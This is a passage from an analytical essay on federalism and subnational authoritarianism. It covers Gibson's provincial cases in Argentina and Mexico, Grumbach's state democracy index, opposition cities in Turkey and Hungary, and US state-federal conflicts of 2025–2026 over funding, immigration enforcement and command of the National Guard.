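The opposite danger is a province that escapes national control and abuses its own people. In *Boundary Control* (2005), the political scientist Edward Gibson asks how such a province can stay authoritarian in a democratic country. He starts from the general point that the stronger side in an unequal fight wants to keep it private, while the weaker side wants to bring in outsiders. A provincial boss therefore tries to keep disputes local, and his opponents try to make them national.

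Gibson describes three ways authoritarian rulers keep control of a province. The ruler dominates the province's legislature, courts and towns. He makes himself useful in national politics, usually by delivering votes. And he controls the links between provincial and national politics, such as national grants, party nominations and the national officials who work in the province.

Carlos Juárez first governed Santiago del Estero, a poor province in northern Argentina, in 1949, and it elected him again after the country returned to democracy in 1983. The national government funded nearly 90 percent of the provincial budget, and Juárez decided who got the money, so even opposition mayors had to cooperate with him. Election rules favored the countryside and the largest party. In 2002 his Peronist party won 71 percent of the seats in the provincial legislature with 38 percent of the vote. When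 the main newspaper reprinted national articles critical of his wife, Mercedes Aragonés, then governor, supporters filed hundreds of lawsuits, and the paper stopped reprinting such articles. The provincial intelligence service kept more than 40,000 secret files in a province of 800,000 people.

Presidents mostly left Juárez alone because he helped them. After riots in December 1993, President Carlos Menem put the province under national administration, but he did not break up the Juárez machine, which produced large majorities for Menem. Juárez, then a senator, supported the constitutional change that let Menem run again. In 1995, Juárez returned as governor with 65 percent of the vote.

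Juárez's rule ended after someone found the bodies of two young women in a field in February 2003. Investigators linked the murders to people close to the Juárez family. Local women organized silent marches with the Catholic bishop's support, and the church brought the case to the national justice minister, a devout Catholic. President Néstor Kirchner also had a political motive to intervene, since Juárez had ties to Kirchner's rivals and the province had voted for Menem in 2003. In April 2004 Kirchner removed the provincial government and had Juárez and his wife arrested.

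Legally, this closely resembles what Papen did to Prussia. A president judged that a province had failed, dismissed its elected leaders and sent his own man to run it. Kirchner's agent even said that the next governor should belong to the president's side. But ten months later the province held its first clean election in generations, the president's candidate lost, and the winner took office. Papen never intended to give Prussia back. The power to remove a provincial government can rescue people or help a dictator, so it matters a great deal whether someone other than the president decides when the intervention ends.

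The Mexican state of Oaxaca shows that democracy in the capital can make a provincial ruler stronger. Until 2000, presidents from the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) could discipline the party's governors. Vicente Fox, who won the presidency that year for another party, needed the help of PRI governors in Congress and had little reason to confront Oaxaca's governor, José Murat. Murat replaced national officials who supervised spending in the state with people he preferred, and in five years he suspended or removed the authorities of 140 of its 570 municipalities. In 2004, national opposition parties forced their reluctant local branches to unite against his chosen successor, but the alliance lost by 44.3 percent to 47.5, amid reports of fraud.

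Gibson's two provinces can show how this works, but they are too few to show how often it happens, and he does not claim that they do. In a later book, he applied the same account to the American South under Jim Crow, which he treats as a case of subnational authoritarianism.

### Measuring democracy in the American states

U.S. states differ in how fairly they run elections, though nothing in the country today resembles the Juárez regime. In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, Jacob Grumbach (2022) built a State Democracy Index to measure these differences from 2000 to 2018. It combines 51 indicators, including waiting times at the polls, election-day registration, voting rights for people with felony convictions, election audits, partisan bias in district maps, and how closely policy follows public opinion.

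Grumbach did not decide himself how much each indicator should count. He assumed that every state has an underlying level of democracy in each year, θ, which nobody can observe directly, and that it shows up in each indicator as

indicator = β × θ − α + error

Here α sets the indicator's starting level, and β is how strongly it moves with θ. A statistical program estimates α, β and θ together from the data. If states that allow election-day registration also tend to have short lines and fair maps, registration gets a large positive β. An indicator unrelated to the others gets a β near zero and hardly affects the score.

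He then compared score changes in states where Republicans gained control of the governorship and both legislative chambers with those in other states over the same years. This removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as Alabama's history. Full Republican control lowered a state's score by 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a state from the middle of the ranking to about 34th of 50. Close competition between the parties slightly raised scores, while polarization and changes in a state's racial makeup made little difference.

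North Carolina was among the most democratic states on this measure in 2000 and near the bottom by 2018. Republicans won both chambers of its legislature in 2010 and redrew the districts. In 2018 they won 50.3 percent of the two-party vote for the U.S. House and 10 of the state's 13 seats. Wisconsin fell in much the same way, while Illinois and Vermont rose.

The most common complaint is that the choice of indicators decides the result. *The Myth of Measuring Democracy*, published by the conservative news site Washington Free Beacon, pointed out that 16 of the 61 indicators in an earlier version measured gerrymandering, which Republicans had recently done more of. It also objected that states lose points for popular policies, such as requiring voters to show identification. Grumbach admitted that this was a "fundamental" problem he had not solved. No statistical method can settle whether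 it is democratic to adopt a rule that a majority supports but that makes voting harder for a minority.

He has a partial answer on gerrymandering, because the index also penalizes maps that favor Democrats. He also got similar results when he gave every indicator equal weight, but equal weighting does not help if too many indicators measure the same thing. Another problem is that his method gives more weight to indicators that move together, which in a polarized country could partly reflect party loyalty. If Republican legislatures everywhere adopt the same package of election laws, the method will give that package a lot of weight, even if some of the laws do little harm.

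Much of the measured decline came from maps and voting rules adopted after the 2010 elections, when Republicans won many statehouses just before the states had to redraw their districts. The finding is therefore good evidence of what Republican state governments did in that decade, but weaker evidence of what either party would do with the same opportunity. Grumbach's *State Democracy Index 2.0* extends the data to 2023, and *Economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (2025) uses the new version and repeats the partisan finding. But the new data don't cover 2025, when Texas redrew its districts to favor Republicans and California's voters approved a map meant to elect more Democrats.

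### Brake or training ground

Politicians have sometimes gained experience in provincial government before weakening democracy nationally. Frick, who signed the laws that ended the Länder's self-government, had become the first Nazi minister in any Land when he joined Thuringia's government in January 1930. There he obtained an enabling act and tried to fill the police with Nazis, three years before Hitler's government did both nationally. In response, the national government temporarily withheld its police grants from Thuringia. In 1932 the Land of Brunswick, where another Nazi was interior minister, gave Hitler a government post that made him a German citizen, so that he could run for president.

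In Russia, the governors' political machines helped Putin more than their resistance hurt him. Most governors joined his party and delivered votes for it, and Shaimiev's Tatarstan gave Putin more than 80 percent of its vote in the 2004 presidential election.

Grossmann's *Is democracy declining in the American states?* summarizes Grumbach's finding that states copy electorally successful policies only from states run by the same party. Brandeis hoped that states would learn which policies served the public. A legislature can also learn which maps and voting rules best keep it in power, and *Agonistic Federalism* credits Grumbach with showing that states can incubate anti-democratic tactics.

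Federalism slowed some of these takeovers. Prussia's government and police obstructed the Nazis until Papen removed them, and he had to break the constitution to do it. The benefit lasted longer in Venezuela. Henrique Capriles won the governorship of Miranda in 2008 and kept it, although the office lost some of its powers. Being governor gave him a record to run on and gave voters elsewhere a reason to notice him. In April 2013, after Chávez's death, he lost the presidential election to Nicolás Maduro by about 1.5 percentage points in the official count.

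## 2019–2026: states and cities opposing national executives

Opposition politicians in Turkey and Hungary have used city halls much as Capriles used his governorship, to build a record and find an audience. Because both countries are unitary, their cities had weaker legal protection than states in a federation have. Their constitutions provide for elected local councils, but the national legislature largely decides what a city may do and how much money it keeps. Brazilian and American states draw their powers from a national constitution, and a president can't dismiss their governors at will.

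### Istanbul and Budapest

Ekrem İmamoğlu, from Turkey's main opposition party, won Istanbul's mayoral election in March 2019 by about 13,000 votes. The national election board annulled the result, and he won the rerun in June by about 800,000. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party thereby lost control of contracts and grants in a city of some 16 million people. İmamoğlu soon stopped 357 million lira in city payments to foundations, several of which had ties to Erdoğan's family or party. Erdoğan knew the office could launch a national career, because his own rise had begun when he was Istanbul's mayor in the 1990s.

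Turkish law lets the interior minister suspend a mayor who is under investigation over official duties. The government first used such powers against Kurdish mayors in the southeast. A pro-Kurdish party won 65 municipalities in 2019, and the government put its own appointees in charge of 48 of them, usually citing terrorism cases.

Istanbul's voters reelected İmamoğlu in 2024, and polls suggested that he could beat Erdoğan. On March 18, 2025, Istanbul University canceled his university degree, which presidential candidates must have. Police detained him the next day, and on March 23 a court jailed him on corruption charges, which he denies. His party held its presidential primary that day and counted about 15 million votes for him, mostly from nonmembers. He was still in prison when his trial opened in March 2026. The city council elected another member of his party as acting mayor, so the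 opposition kept control of the city government even though it could no longer run its best candidate.

Hungary's government mainly targeted Budapest's finances. Opposition candidate Gergely Karácsony was elected mayor in October 2019. During the pandemic, the government took the vehicle tax from all municipalities and halved the business tax for smaller firms, an important source of income for Budapest. Towns with fewer than 25,000 people were compensated automatically, while larger cities, many of them run by the opposition, had to negotiate. Richer municipalities also pay a "solidarity contribution" to the national budget, and Budapest's rose from about 5 billion forints in 2018 to 89 billion in 2025. These rules formally applied to everyone, and taking money from the richest city for poor villages is easy to defend, so few people outside Budapest had a reason to be alarmed.

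The city could still sometimes protect people. When police banned the Pride march of June 2025 under a new national law, Karácsony declared it a municipal event, which he said needed no permission. At least 100,000 people marched and the police did not stop them. Prosecutors charged Karácsony the following January.

Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost power after sixteen years in the national election of April 12, 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament. Budapest's city hall deserves only a little of the credit, because Magyar had been an insider in Orbán's party until 2024 and built his movement by touring the country. In 2022 the opposition had united behind a mayor, Péter Márki-Zay of the southern town of Hódmezővásárhely, and Orbán had beaten him easily.

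### Brazil's governors

Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed Covid-19 as a "little flu" and wanted businesses to stay open. In March 2020 he issued a decree that tried to give the national government control over which services were essential and how far states could restrict movement. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously on April 15 that states and municipalities could set their own health rules, because the constitution makes health a responsibility of all three levels of government. Bolsonaro had not yet appointed any of the justices. The governors also controlled the police and most of the health workers needed to enforce their rules, so he could not easily get around the ruling.

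The state of São Paulo then acquired a vaccine supply that the president would need. Its Butantan Institute arranged to make a Chinese vaccine, and in October 2020 Bolsonaro canceled his own health ministry's plan to buy 46 million doses of it. By January he had hardly any other vaccine to offer, and the ministry signed a contract for the same number. São Paulo gave the country's first shot on January 17, 2021, minutes after the national regulator approved the vaccine.

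The ruling was a clear success for protection from a national executive, but it protected governors' power to close shops and churches. Someone who cares mainly about individual rights against any government could count that as a loss. The ruling also didn't guarantee good policy, and around 700,000 Brazilians died of Covid.

### Three ways to pressure an American state

The law professors Aziz Huq and Zachary Clopton think the second Trump administration has changed how the national government and the states deal with each other. In *Agonistic Federalism*, they describe a "zero-sum, no-holds-barred" contest between the two, driven by partisan hostility. They call it zero-sum because the two sides are fighting over who gets to decide as well as what the policy should be. It is no-holds-barred, they say, because officials use whatever powers they have, even ones unrelated to the dispute, and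 often disregard custom and precedent.

Their best earlier example is from 2019. After California agreed with four automakers on stricter fuel economy standards than the national ones, the first Trump administration withdrew the state's permission to set its own emission rules and opened an antitrust investigation into its dealings with the companies. It also threatened to withhold the state's highway money and sought penalties for water pollution.

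Huq and Clopton argue that the national government has relied on three tactics since 2025. One is using shared programs to coerce states, as when it cut off food money to Maine. Just Security's *Introduction to “Fight Back”* gives another example, a threat to cut off all federal funds to California's two public university systems. Such threats are hard to resist because a state whose schools and clinics depend on national money can't replace it within a budget year.

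The second tactic is to withdraw public goods that states rely on. The agency that includes the National Weather Service lost about 15 percent of its staff. This fits the model less well than the threats over money, because the cuts also hurt Kentucky and Texas, which had voted for Trump. They could simply be budget cuts. States have replaced some of what the national government withdrew. *The war over federalism* (Gale and West, 2025) reports that California, Oregon and Washington formed a "health alliance" to coordinate guidance and pool resources after the national government became less supportive of vaccines. Weather satellites would be harder for states to replace than vaccine advice, which is fairly cheap to provide.

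The third tactic is to arrest or prosecute officials. National officers arrested New York City's comptroller in June 2025 as he tried to escort an immigrant to a court hearing. In October the Justice Department indicted New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who had earlier won a civil fraud case against Trump. A national judge threw out the indictment in November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, and two grand juries then refused to indict her again. No court stopped İmamoğlu's prosecution. Judges and grand jurors who were independent of the president protected James, and a unitary country could have both.

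Huq and Clopton define the hostility as mutual, but they concede that the states did not at first respond in kind. California later did when it redrew its House districts to counter Texas's redistricting, but the states mostly relied on lawsuits.

### Lawsuits over canceled money

By the start of March 2026, opponents had filed 198 lawsuits over Trump's use of federal funding, according to a New York Times count reported in AlterNet's *Trump's faces lopsided record of losses*. The count appears to include suits by cities, universities and charities as well as states. Judges had ruled against Trump in these cases far more often than for him.

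No tracker gives a success rate for state suits over money alone, but counts that cover every subject, from grants to demands for state data, agree closely. The Colorado Sun (2025) keeps a list of Colorado's suits. By June 17, 2026 there were 66, and courts had at least temporarily blocked the policy in 36 and left it in place in 8, with 22 pending:

36 ÷ (36 + 8) ≈ 82 percent

By September 2026, the Progressive State Leaders Committee, which supports Democratic attorneys general, had counted 136 state suits and 71 wins in 87 rulings, also an 82 percent win rate. States seem to do better than other plaintiffs. *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) reported that Just Security's tracker of all suits against the administration passed 1,000 in November. Plaintiffs had won relief in 66 percent of the cases with a ruling (EconoTimes, *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many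 Cases*, 2026).

These rates make the states look somewhat stronger than they are. Attorneys general pick cases they expect to win and file them where they expect sympathetic judges. Many of the wins are also temporary. The Copper Courier found that Arizona obtained an injunction in 80 percent of its suits that had a ruling, but appeals courts overturned four of those injunctions. The political scientist John Kincaid wrote around September 2025 that the Supreme Court had mostly let Trump's policies continue while lower courts considered them. His *Trump Tramples American Federalism* also cites a Washington Post finding that by July 2025 plaintiffs had accused the administration of defying or frustrating judges in 57 of 165 cases it had lost.

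Still, large sums are at stake. Illinois's attorney general says lawsuits have protected more than $6.6 billion for the state, according to Capitol News Illinois. In January 2026, five states won a temporary order against a freeze on over $10 billion for child care and social services (NOTUS, *Democrats Are Winning in Court on One Key Issue*). Some victories are more lasting. In July 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the administration had acted illegally when it cut millions of dollars in grants in summer 2025 (Redman 2026, *Wisconsin, coalition of states, win lawsuit against Trump administration cutting federal grants*).

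Many of these cases depend more on the powers of Congress than on those of the states. A state typically wins by showing that Congress appropriated the money and that the president had no authority to withhold it or attach new conditions. Federalism provides a plaintiff with lawyers, a budget and a direct loss to sue over. The states thus help one branch of the national government check another, which is a version of Madison's double security that he did not spell out.

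Residents of states that don't sue may gain nothing from other states' lawsuits. In April 2025 the Education Department told more than 200 recipients, including a cooperative of Kentucky school districts, that it would end their grants for school mental health services. *The Stark Divide in the States Recouping K-12 Grants* (Stone, 2026) describes how differently states have fared in getting such money back. A June 2025 Supreme Court ruling made this problem worse by limiting judges' power to block a policy nationwide. Whether a school keeps its counselor therefore depends partly on whether its state's attorney general is willing to sue the president.

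States that win in court may also have to sue again. In the summer of 2026, the department made another attempt to cut school mental health grants. The States United Democracy Center's *States vs. Federal Overreach* reports that fifteen states sued and a judge temporarily blocked the cuts in September.

Some Democratic leaders have proposed withholding federal tax payments, a bolder response that they call "soft secession". Gale and West calculate that New York pays $89 billion more in federal taxes than it receives in federal grants, and California $78 billion more. But the federal government can tax people directly, a power Brutus feared in 1787, so residents and companies pay most of that money straight to the national tax agency. A governor could withhold little more than the federal taxes that the state deducts from its own employees' pay, and anyone else who withheld taxes would risk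 prosecution.

### New Jersey's parking lots

In February 2026 Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey barred national immigration agents from using state property, such as parking lots, to stage raids. Her order also kept them out of private areas of state buildings unless they had a judge's authorization. The national administration sued, arguing that the order interfered with national law enforcement. In September a judge dismissed the suit, and the restrictions remain in force, according to States United Democracy Center, an advocacy group that backs the states in these disputes.

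Sherrill's order resembles the 1843 Massachusetts law that closed the state's jails to slave catchers, and it has the same limit. Agents may still conduct raids in New Jersey, and can start them from national property. The Washington Examiner's *Trump agenda corners Democratic leaders to embrace states' rights* reported in 2025 that agents were already using bases, warehouses and ports of entry in cities that refused to cooperate. A refusal like this makes raids less convenient, and it may protect people inside a state child care center more than it protects people on the street outside.

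### Two killings in Minneapolis

A state can also prosecute national officers who commit crimes. Such an officer can have the case moved to a national court and claim immunity, which protects him if he was carrying out his duties and reasonably believed that what he did was necessary. But if he is convicted, the president can't pardon him, because presidential pardons cover only national crimes. So in principle the states can hold national officers to account even when the president won't.

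By January 2026, the administration had sent thousands of officers to Minneapolis and St. Paul, Minnesota, in what the Department of Homeland Security called its largest immigration operation ever. On January 7 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good. An agent later shot and wounded Julio Sosa-Celis, and on January 24 agents killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Good and Pretti were both US citizens who had been observing the operation. Huq and Clopton write that national officials quickly called the two domestic terrorists, seemingly without evidence, and pushed out an FBI official who tried to investigate Good's death.

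Minnesota had prosecutors and jurisdiction, but the national government held much of the evidence. On the evening of Pretti's death, the state won an emergency order that barred national agencies from destroying or altering it (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Court issues emergency order barring DHS and other agencies from destroying evidence* (2026)). In February, national officials refused to cooperate with state investigators on the Pretti case, according to the local prosecutor, the Hennepin County Attorney's Office (2026). The office formally demanded the evidence, and on March 24 the state and county sued for it. They argued that the national government may not hide evidence to shield its officers from a state criminal investigation, according to OPB's *Minnesota sues Trump administration over shootings* (2026).

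In July, nearly six months after Pretti's death, the Justice Department quietly gave state investigators a substantial amount of evidence on both killings, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Feds quietly share evidence in Good and Pretti shootings with Minnesota investigators* (2026). The lawsuit may have helped, but nobody has shown why the department changed course. In August there was still no timeline for charges, and a lawyer for Pretti's family said the national government was still obstructing the inquiry (Blume (2026), in *ICE shootings*). In late October, Pretti's parents said the government was shielding the agents, according to the Associated Press's *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* (2026).

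Minnesota had also asked a federal judge to stop the whole operation, but she refused on January 31. Less than two weeks later, the administration announced that it was ending the operation. By then, bystanders' videos of the shootings had caused a national outcry. The videos probably did more to end the operation than any power the state had, though the state's open investigation helped keep the killings in the news.

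### The administration's case

Under the Constitution, valid national law overrides conflicting state law, and immigration is mainly a national responsibility. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2012, when it blocked parts of a strict Arizona immigration law that the Obama administration had challenged. The argument is that if Arizona can't enforce immigration law more strictly than national policy allows, Illinois shouldn't be able to frustrate enforcement. The Trump administration accepts that it can't order state police to help. But it says that "sanctuary" states and cities, which refuse to help immigration officers, also actively interfere with them, as John Malcolm of the conservative Heritage Foundation told the Washington Examiner.

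The administration also claims a mandate. Trump won the 2024 election after promising mass deportations, and in August 2025, 53 percent of Americans approved of how he was handling crime. On this view, a governor who obstructs the president puts one state's voters above the nation's, as Riker accused southern governors of doing.

The argument from national supremacy is strong when a state obstructs agents who are enforcing a law that Congress passed. It is much weaker when a state only refuses to help, which is why a judge dismissed the administration's suit against Illinois and Chicago. It hardly applies when a president withholds funds that Congress appropriated, because that isn't enforcing national law. Just Security points out that earlier conflicts were mostly about whether national laws or court orders were valid, whereas recent ones are often about presidential actions that violate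 national laws.

Governors also have mandates. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, said in June 2025 that national forces were staying in Los Angeles "to liberate the city from the socialists". Kincaid replies that the Constitution guarantees each state a republican government, so removing a state's leaders is up to its own voters.

Conservatives add that Democrats embraced states' rights only when they lost the presidency. John Shu, a lawyer who served in both Bush administrations, told the Washington Examiner that "there is definitely some hypocrisy." The record supports him, but it shows Republicans doing the same. Democratic attorneys general filed 155 suits against Trump's first administration and Republican ones filed 122 against Biden's, according to counts by the political scientist Paul Nolette that Stone cites. In 2023, Republican states persuaded the Supreme Court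 to throw out Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion in student loans, according to Bloomberg Government. Kincaid observes that most presidents support federalism only when it helps them.

The check can work even when officials use it hypocritically. Madison expected officeholders to defend their powers out of ambition, and a suit brought for partisan reasons can still stop an illegal act.

### What resistance achieved

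The American lawsuits have most often delayed policies, which is more useful against a president with a fixed term than against a ruler like Erdoğan, who has governed since 2003. A court order that delays a policy for a year uses up a quarter of a presidential term. But delay also hurts the states, because a school district that can't tell whether a grant will survive the next appeal may not hire the counselor the grant would pay for.

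States have been worse at forcing the national government to reveal what it knows. In the Pretti case, Minnesota stopped the destruction of evidence within hours but waited months to see much of it, and witnesses' memories fade in that time. Even so, without a state investigation there might have been no independent official inquiry into either killing.

State or city office has been a less reliable base for beating a national leader than the careers of Capriles and İmamoğlu suggest. João Doria, the governor who brought the vaccine to São Paulo, dropped out of Brazil's 2022 presidential race with little support. Bolsonaro lost that October to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former president who had never been a governor or mayor. In the United States, the governors of California and Illinois have gained national followings by opposing Trump, but they have yet to face voters outside their own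 states. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so the states will have allies in control of national spending from January, though it is hard to tell how much the states' resistance contributed to the victory.

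## 2025–2026: who commands the National Guard

Most of these disputes were over money and evidence, but the most serious was over soldiers. In 2025 the president used the National Guard, the successor to Madison's militia, in American cities over governors' objections.

### How the militia got two commanders

Congress passed two militia acts in May 1792. One required nearly every able-bodied white man aged 18 to 44 to enroll in his state's militia and bring his own musket. The other let the president call the militia into national service against an invasion or insurrection, or when people resisting national law were too strong for the courts and marshals. During the War of 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to send their men, saying that no such emergency existed. The Supreme Court held in 1827 that the president alone decides whether one exists.

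Few men took militia drill seriously, and volunteer units gradually replaced the enrolled militia. The Dick Act of 1903 gave these units national money and weapons if they trained to army standards. But the Constitution lets Congress call out the militia only to execute the laws, suppress insurrections and repel invasions, which seemed to rule out fighting abroad. Congress got around this limit in 1933, and since then, according to a Justice Department filing, every recruit has enlisted in both a state's National Guard and a national reserve force at once.

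A 1952 law left governors some control by requiring their consent before the army could send Guard units to train in peacetime. After several governors objected to training in Central America in the 1980s, Congress barred governors from withholding consent because of a mission's location or purpose. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, sued and lost. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the Supreme Court held that Guard members leave the state militia while on national duty. In effect they keep "three hats in their closets", for civilian life, the militia and the army, according to an excerpt in Oxford University Press' *Perpich v. Department of Defense*.

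When they are on duty, their legal position determines who commands them:

| Position | Commander | Who pays | Power to police civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State active duty** | Governor | Usually the state | If state law allows |
| **Title 32 duty** | Governor | National government | If state law allows |
| **Title 10 duty** | President | National government | Only if the Constitution or Congress expressly allows |

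The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits Title 10 duty by barring the army from enforcing the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it. Southern Democrats pushed for the act after federal troops had protected Black voters.

Section 12406 of Title 10 lets the president federalize the Guard when there is a foreign invasion or a rebellion, when there is a danger of either, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute national law. The Insurrection Act gives him broader powers, including the use of regular soldiers. If a state asks, he may help it against an insurrection. He may also act without a request when he considers that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce national law through the courts, or when violence or conspiracy deprives people of their rights or obstructs national law.

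### Little Rock, 1957

President Eisenhower used those powers to protect people from a governor. In September 1957 Orval Faubus of Arkansas posted the state's Guard outside Central High School in Little Rock to keep out nine Black students whom a federal court had told the school to admit. After a judge ordered him to stop interfering, Faubus withdrew the Guard and left the students facing a mob. Eisenhower then sent about 1,000 paratroopers and federalized the whole Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 men.

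Federalizing the Guard gave Eisenhower more troops and took them away from Faubus. Guard units that had turned the students away in early September were protecting them by the end of the year. This runs against Madison's expectation that militiamen would side with their state. Many of these men probably shared the governor's views, but they followed whoever lawfully commanded them. Faubus kept his other powers, and he closed Little Rock's public high schools for the following school year.

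### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

On June 7, 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump federalized 2,000 members of California's Guard. He added 2,000 more two days later, along with about 700 Marines. Fortune (2025) reported that no president had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission since 1965, when Lyndon Johnson used Alabama's Guard to protect civil rights marchers.

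California sued, and Judge Charles Breyer ruled against Trump on June 12. A week later, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let Trump keep command while the case continued. The panel rejected his claim that courts could not review his decision at all, but it held that judges must accept the decision if it was "a colorable assessment" (a plausible one) of the facts and law "within a range of honest judgment". The opinion, *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), cites evidence that protesters threw chunks of concrete at federal officers and used dumpsters as a battering ram. According to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit allows Trump to keep control of National Guard in LA*, the judges also said it did not matter that Trump had bypassed Governor Gavin Newsom by sending the order to the head of California's Guard.

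The June protests were long over by August. That month, according to the California Attorney General's Office (2025), the administration extended the federalization of some California troops through Election Day in November.

Trump next ordered 200 members of Oregon's Guard to protect an immigration building in Portland. Judge Karin Immergut, whom he had appointed, blocked the order on October 4. The administration responded by sending California Guard troops to Portland, and she blocked that too, according to *Trump-Appointed Judge Blocks Trump's Unlawful Redeployment of California National Guard Troops* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). A Ninth Circuit panel sided with Trump on October 20, but the court later agreed to rehear the case. In November, Immergut permanently barred the deployment.

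Also on October 4, Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois Guard to serve in and around Chicago. Members of the Texas Guard followed, with the support of Texas's governor, a Republican like Trump. Madison had imagined neighboring states uniting against a national army, but here a governor helped send his state's militia into another state that did not want it. A judge blocked the Chicago deployment on October 9, and the administration went to the Supreme Court.

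### The Illinois ruling

On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Trump in *Trump v. Illinois*. Both sides had assumed that "regular forces" meant civilian officers such as immigration agents, and had argued over whether protesters were stopping them. The majority concluded that the phrase probably means the regular military.

That made section 12406 much harder to use. The president must be unable to execute the laws with the regular military, and five justices reasoned that this condition probably applies only where the military could lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 usually forbids that, and Trump had not relied on any law that makes an exception. He claimed a constitutional power to use troops to protect federal buildings and staff, and said the act did not apply because such protection is not "executing the laws". But section 12406 lets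 him call up the Guard in order to execute the laws, and the justices saw no reason why protecting buildings should count as that if it did not count under the 1878 act.

The result is odd, because a president must consider regular troops before part-time soldiers from the area. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* explains that this sequence made sense in 1908, when Congress enacted the provision, because people then thought the regular army more disciplined than the militia. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the outcome on narrower grounds, warned that the ruling could lead presidents to use the regular military more. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Illinois did not make the winning argument until the Court asked about it. His procedural complaint is fair, but it does not show that the majority misread the law.

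The administration had told the Court that regular soldiers would do the job badly because their main purpose is to defeat foreign enemies, while Guard members have local knowledge and ties to the community. Madison thought those ties would make the militia hard to use against its neighbors.

Trump soon announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and said he might return "in a much different and stronger form". The ruling was provisional, but it brought about a withdrawal that the governors could not achieve alone.

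### What counts as a rebellion

The Los Angeles case continued after the troops had left. On October 23, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld Breyer's order against the deployment. The panel also found that Trump's claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles was not even colorable, according to a statement from Newsom's office, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026).

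In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, Somin (2026) notes that the decision had little immediate effect, but he thinks it matters for later cases because the court said that judges can review such claims, gave the president only limited deference and defined "rebellion" narrowly. If a president could call any violent protest a rebellion, the rebellion condition would not limit his power to federalize the Guard. But the decision binds courts only in the western states, and the Supreme Court has expressly left open how far judges may review a president's findings.

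The courts were also slow. The first troops reached Los Angeles within a day of Trump's order, while the appeals court took more than sixteen months to rule against it. A president who wanted soldiers in a city for a few weeks, such as around an election, could end the deployment before any appeal was decided.

### Washington, and the law nobody has tested

The troops sent to Washington, D.C., in August 2025 were still there in October 2026. The District has no governor, so the president always commands its Guard. Several Republican governors also sent their own troops on Title 32 duty, which keeps those troops formally under state command and does not require the president to invoke section 12406.

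The District sued in September 2025, arguing that the national government had in practice taken over the visiting troops by having the US Marshals Service deputize them for police work (Tolle, *District of Columbia v. Trump*). A judge ruled for the District that November, but the appeals court let the deployment continue, partly because the District is not a state. Judges questioned the government about the deployment's legality at a hearing on October 14, 2026 (Arab News, *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment*, 2026). The appeal is still pending. If the government wins on broad grounds, a president with enough friendly governors might try the same method in Chicago. A narrower ruling about the District's special status would help such a president less.

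The Insurrection Act is the largest gap. The Illinois ruling did not address it, as Kavanaugh noted, and Trump threatened to use it in Minneapolis in January 2026. Its wording favors the president, because one provision applies whenever he "considers" that obstruction makes ordinary enforcement impracticable. Just Security argues that courts could still interpret the act's terms, as they did with "regular forces", and that the government would struggle to explain why guarding buildings now counted as law enforcement. Both points seem reasonable, but neither would help much against a president who openly sent soldiers to make arrests.

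Congress could limit the act, for example by ending any deployment after a few weeks unless both houses voted to continue it. But a limit strict enough to stop an abusive president may also stop one who is protecting people from their governor. Eisenhower kept troops in Little Rock until the end of the school year, and southern senators would have tried to filibuster a vote to keep them there.

### Madison's comparison today

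Madison calculated that the militia would outnumber a national army by about 17 or 20 to 1. The United States now has roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops and 430,000 Guard members:

1,300,000 ÷ 430,000 ≈ 3

The national side has a three-to-one advantage even if every Guard member backs the states. This is because the militia has shrunk relative to the population. Madison counted on a militia of about one person in six, while the Guard has about one in 800. The army is still within Madison's limit. He thought a country could support at most one soldier for every hundred people, and 1.3 million active-duty troops are only about 0.4 percent of 340 million people.

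If the Guard split evenly, the national side would outnumber the states' side seven to one. A president who federalized the whole Guard would leave governors with none of it. About twenty states keep defense forces that the president cannot federalize, but most of these are made up of a few hundred volunteers each, who help in floods and storms. The states' main armed force is the police. State and local governments employ more than 700,000 sworn officers, but they are spread over thousands of departments and have no common command and little equipment for fighting an army.

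Millions of Americans also own guns, and they are closer in number to Madison's militia than the Guard is. But the states don't appoint officers to lead them, and many would support the president.

A governor today therefore cannot expect to win by force. In 2025 the states relied on judges, and on a president who withdrew troops when he lost in court. They could also hope that soldiers would refuse a sufficiently bad order, but the deployments give little evidence of this. Thousands of California Guard members went to Los Angeles on an order that a court later found unlawful. Military law presumes that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses takes a serious risk. Soldiers are more likely to refuse when they would have to fire on a crowd. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

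### If machines replaced the soldiers

Weapons that choose their own targets already exist. Israel's Harpy, a drone designed in the 1980s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. In Ukraine, human pilots have steered most attack drones, although software can guide some over the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. American policy, revised in 2023, allows autonomous weapons after a senior review and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The national government has used drones to watch protests in the United States. In June 2025, Customs and Border Protection flew human-controlled Predator drones over Los Angeles.

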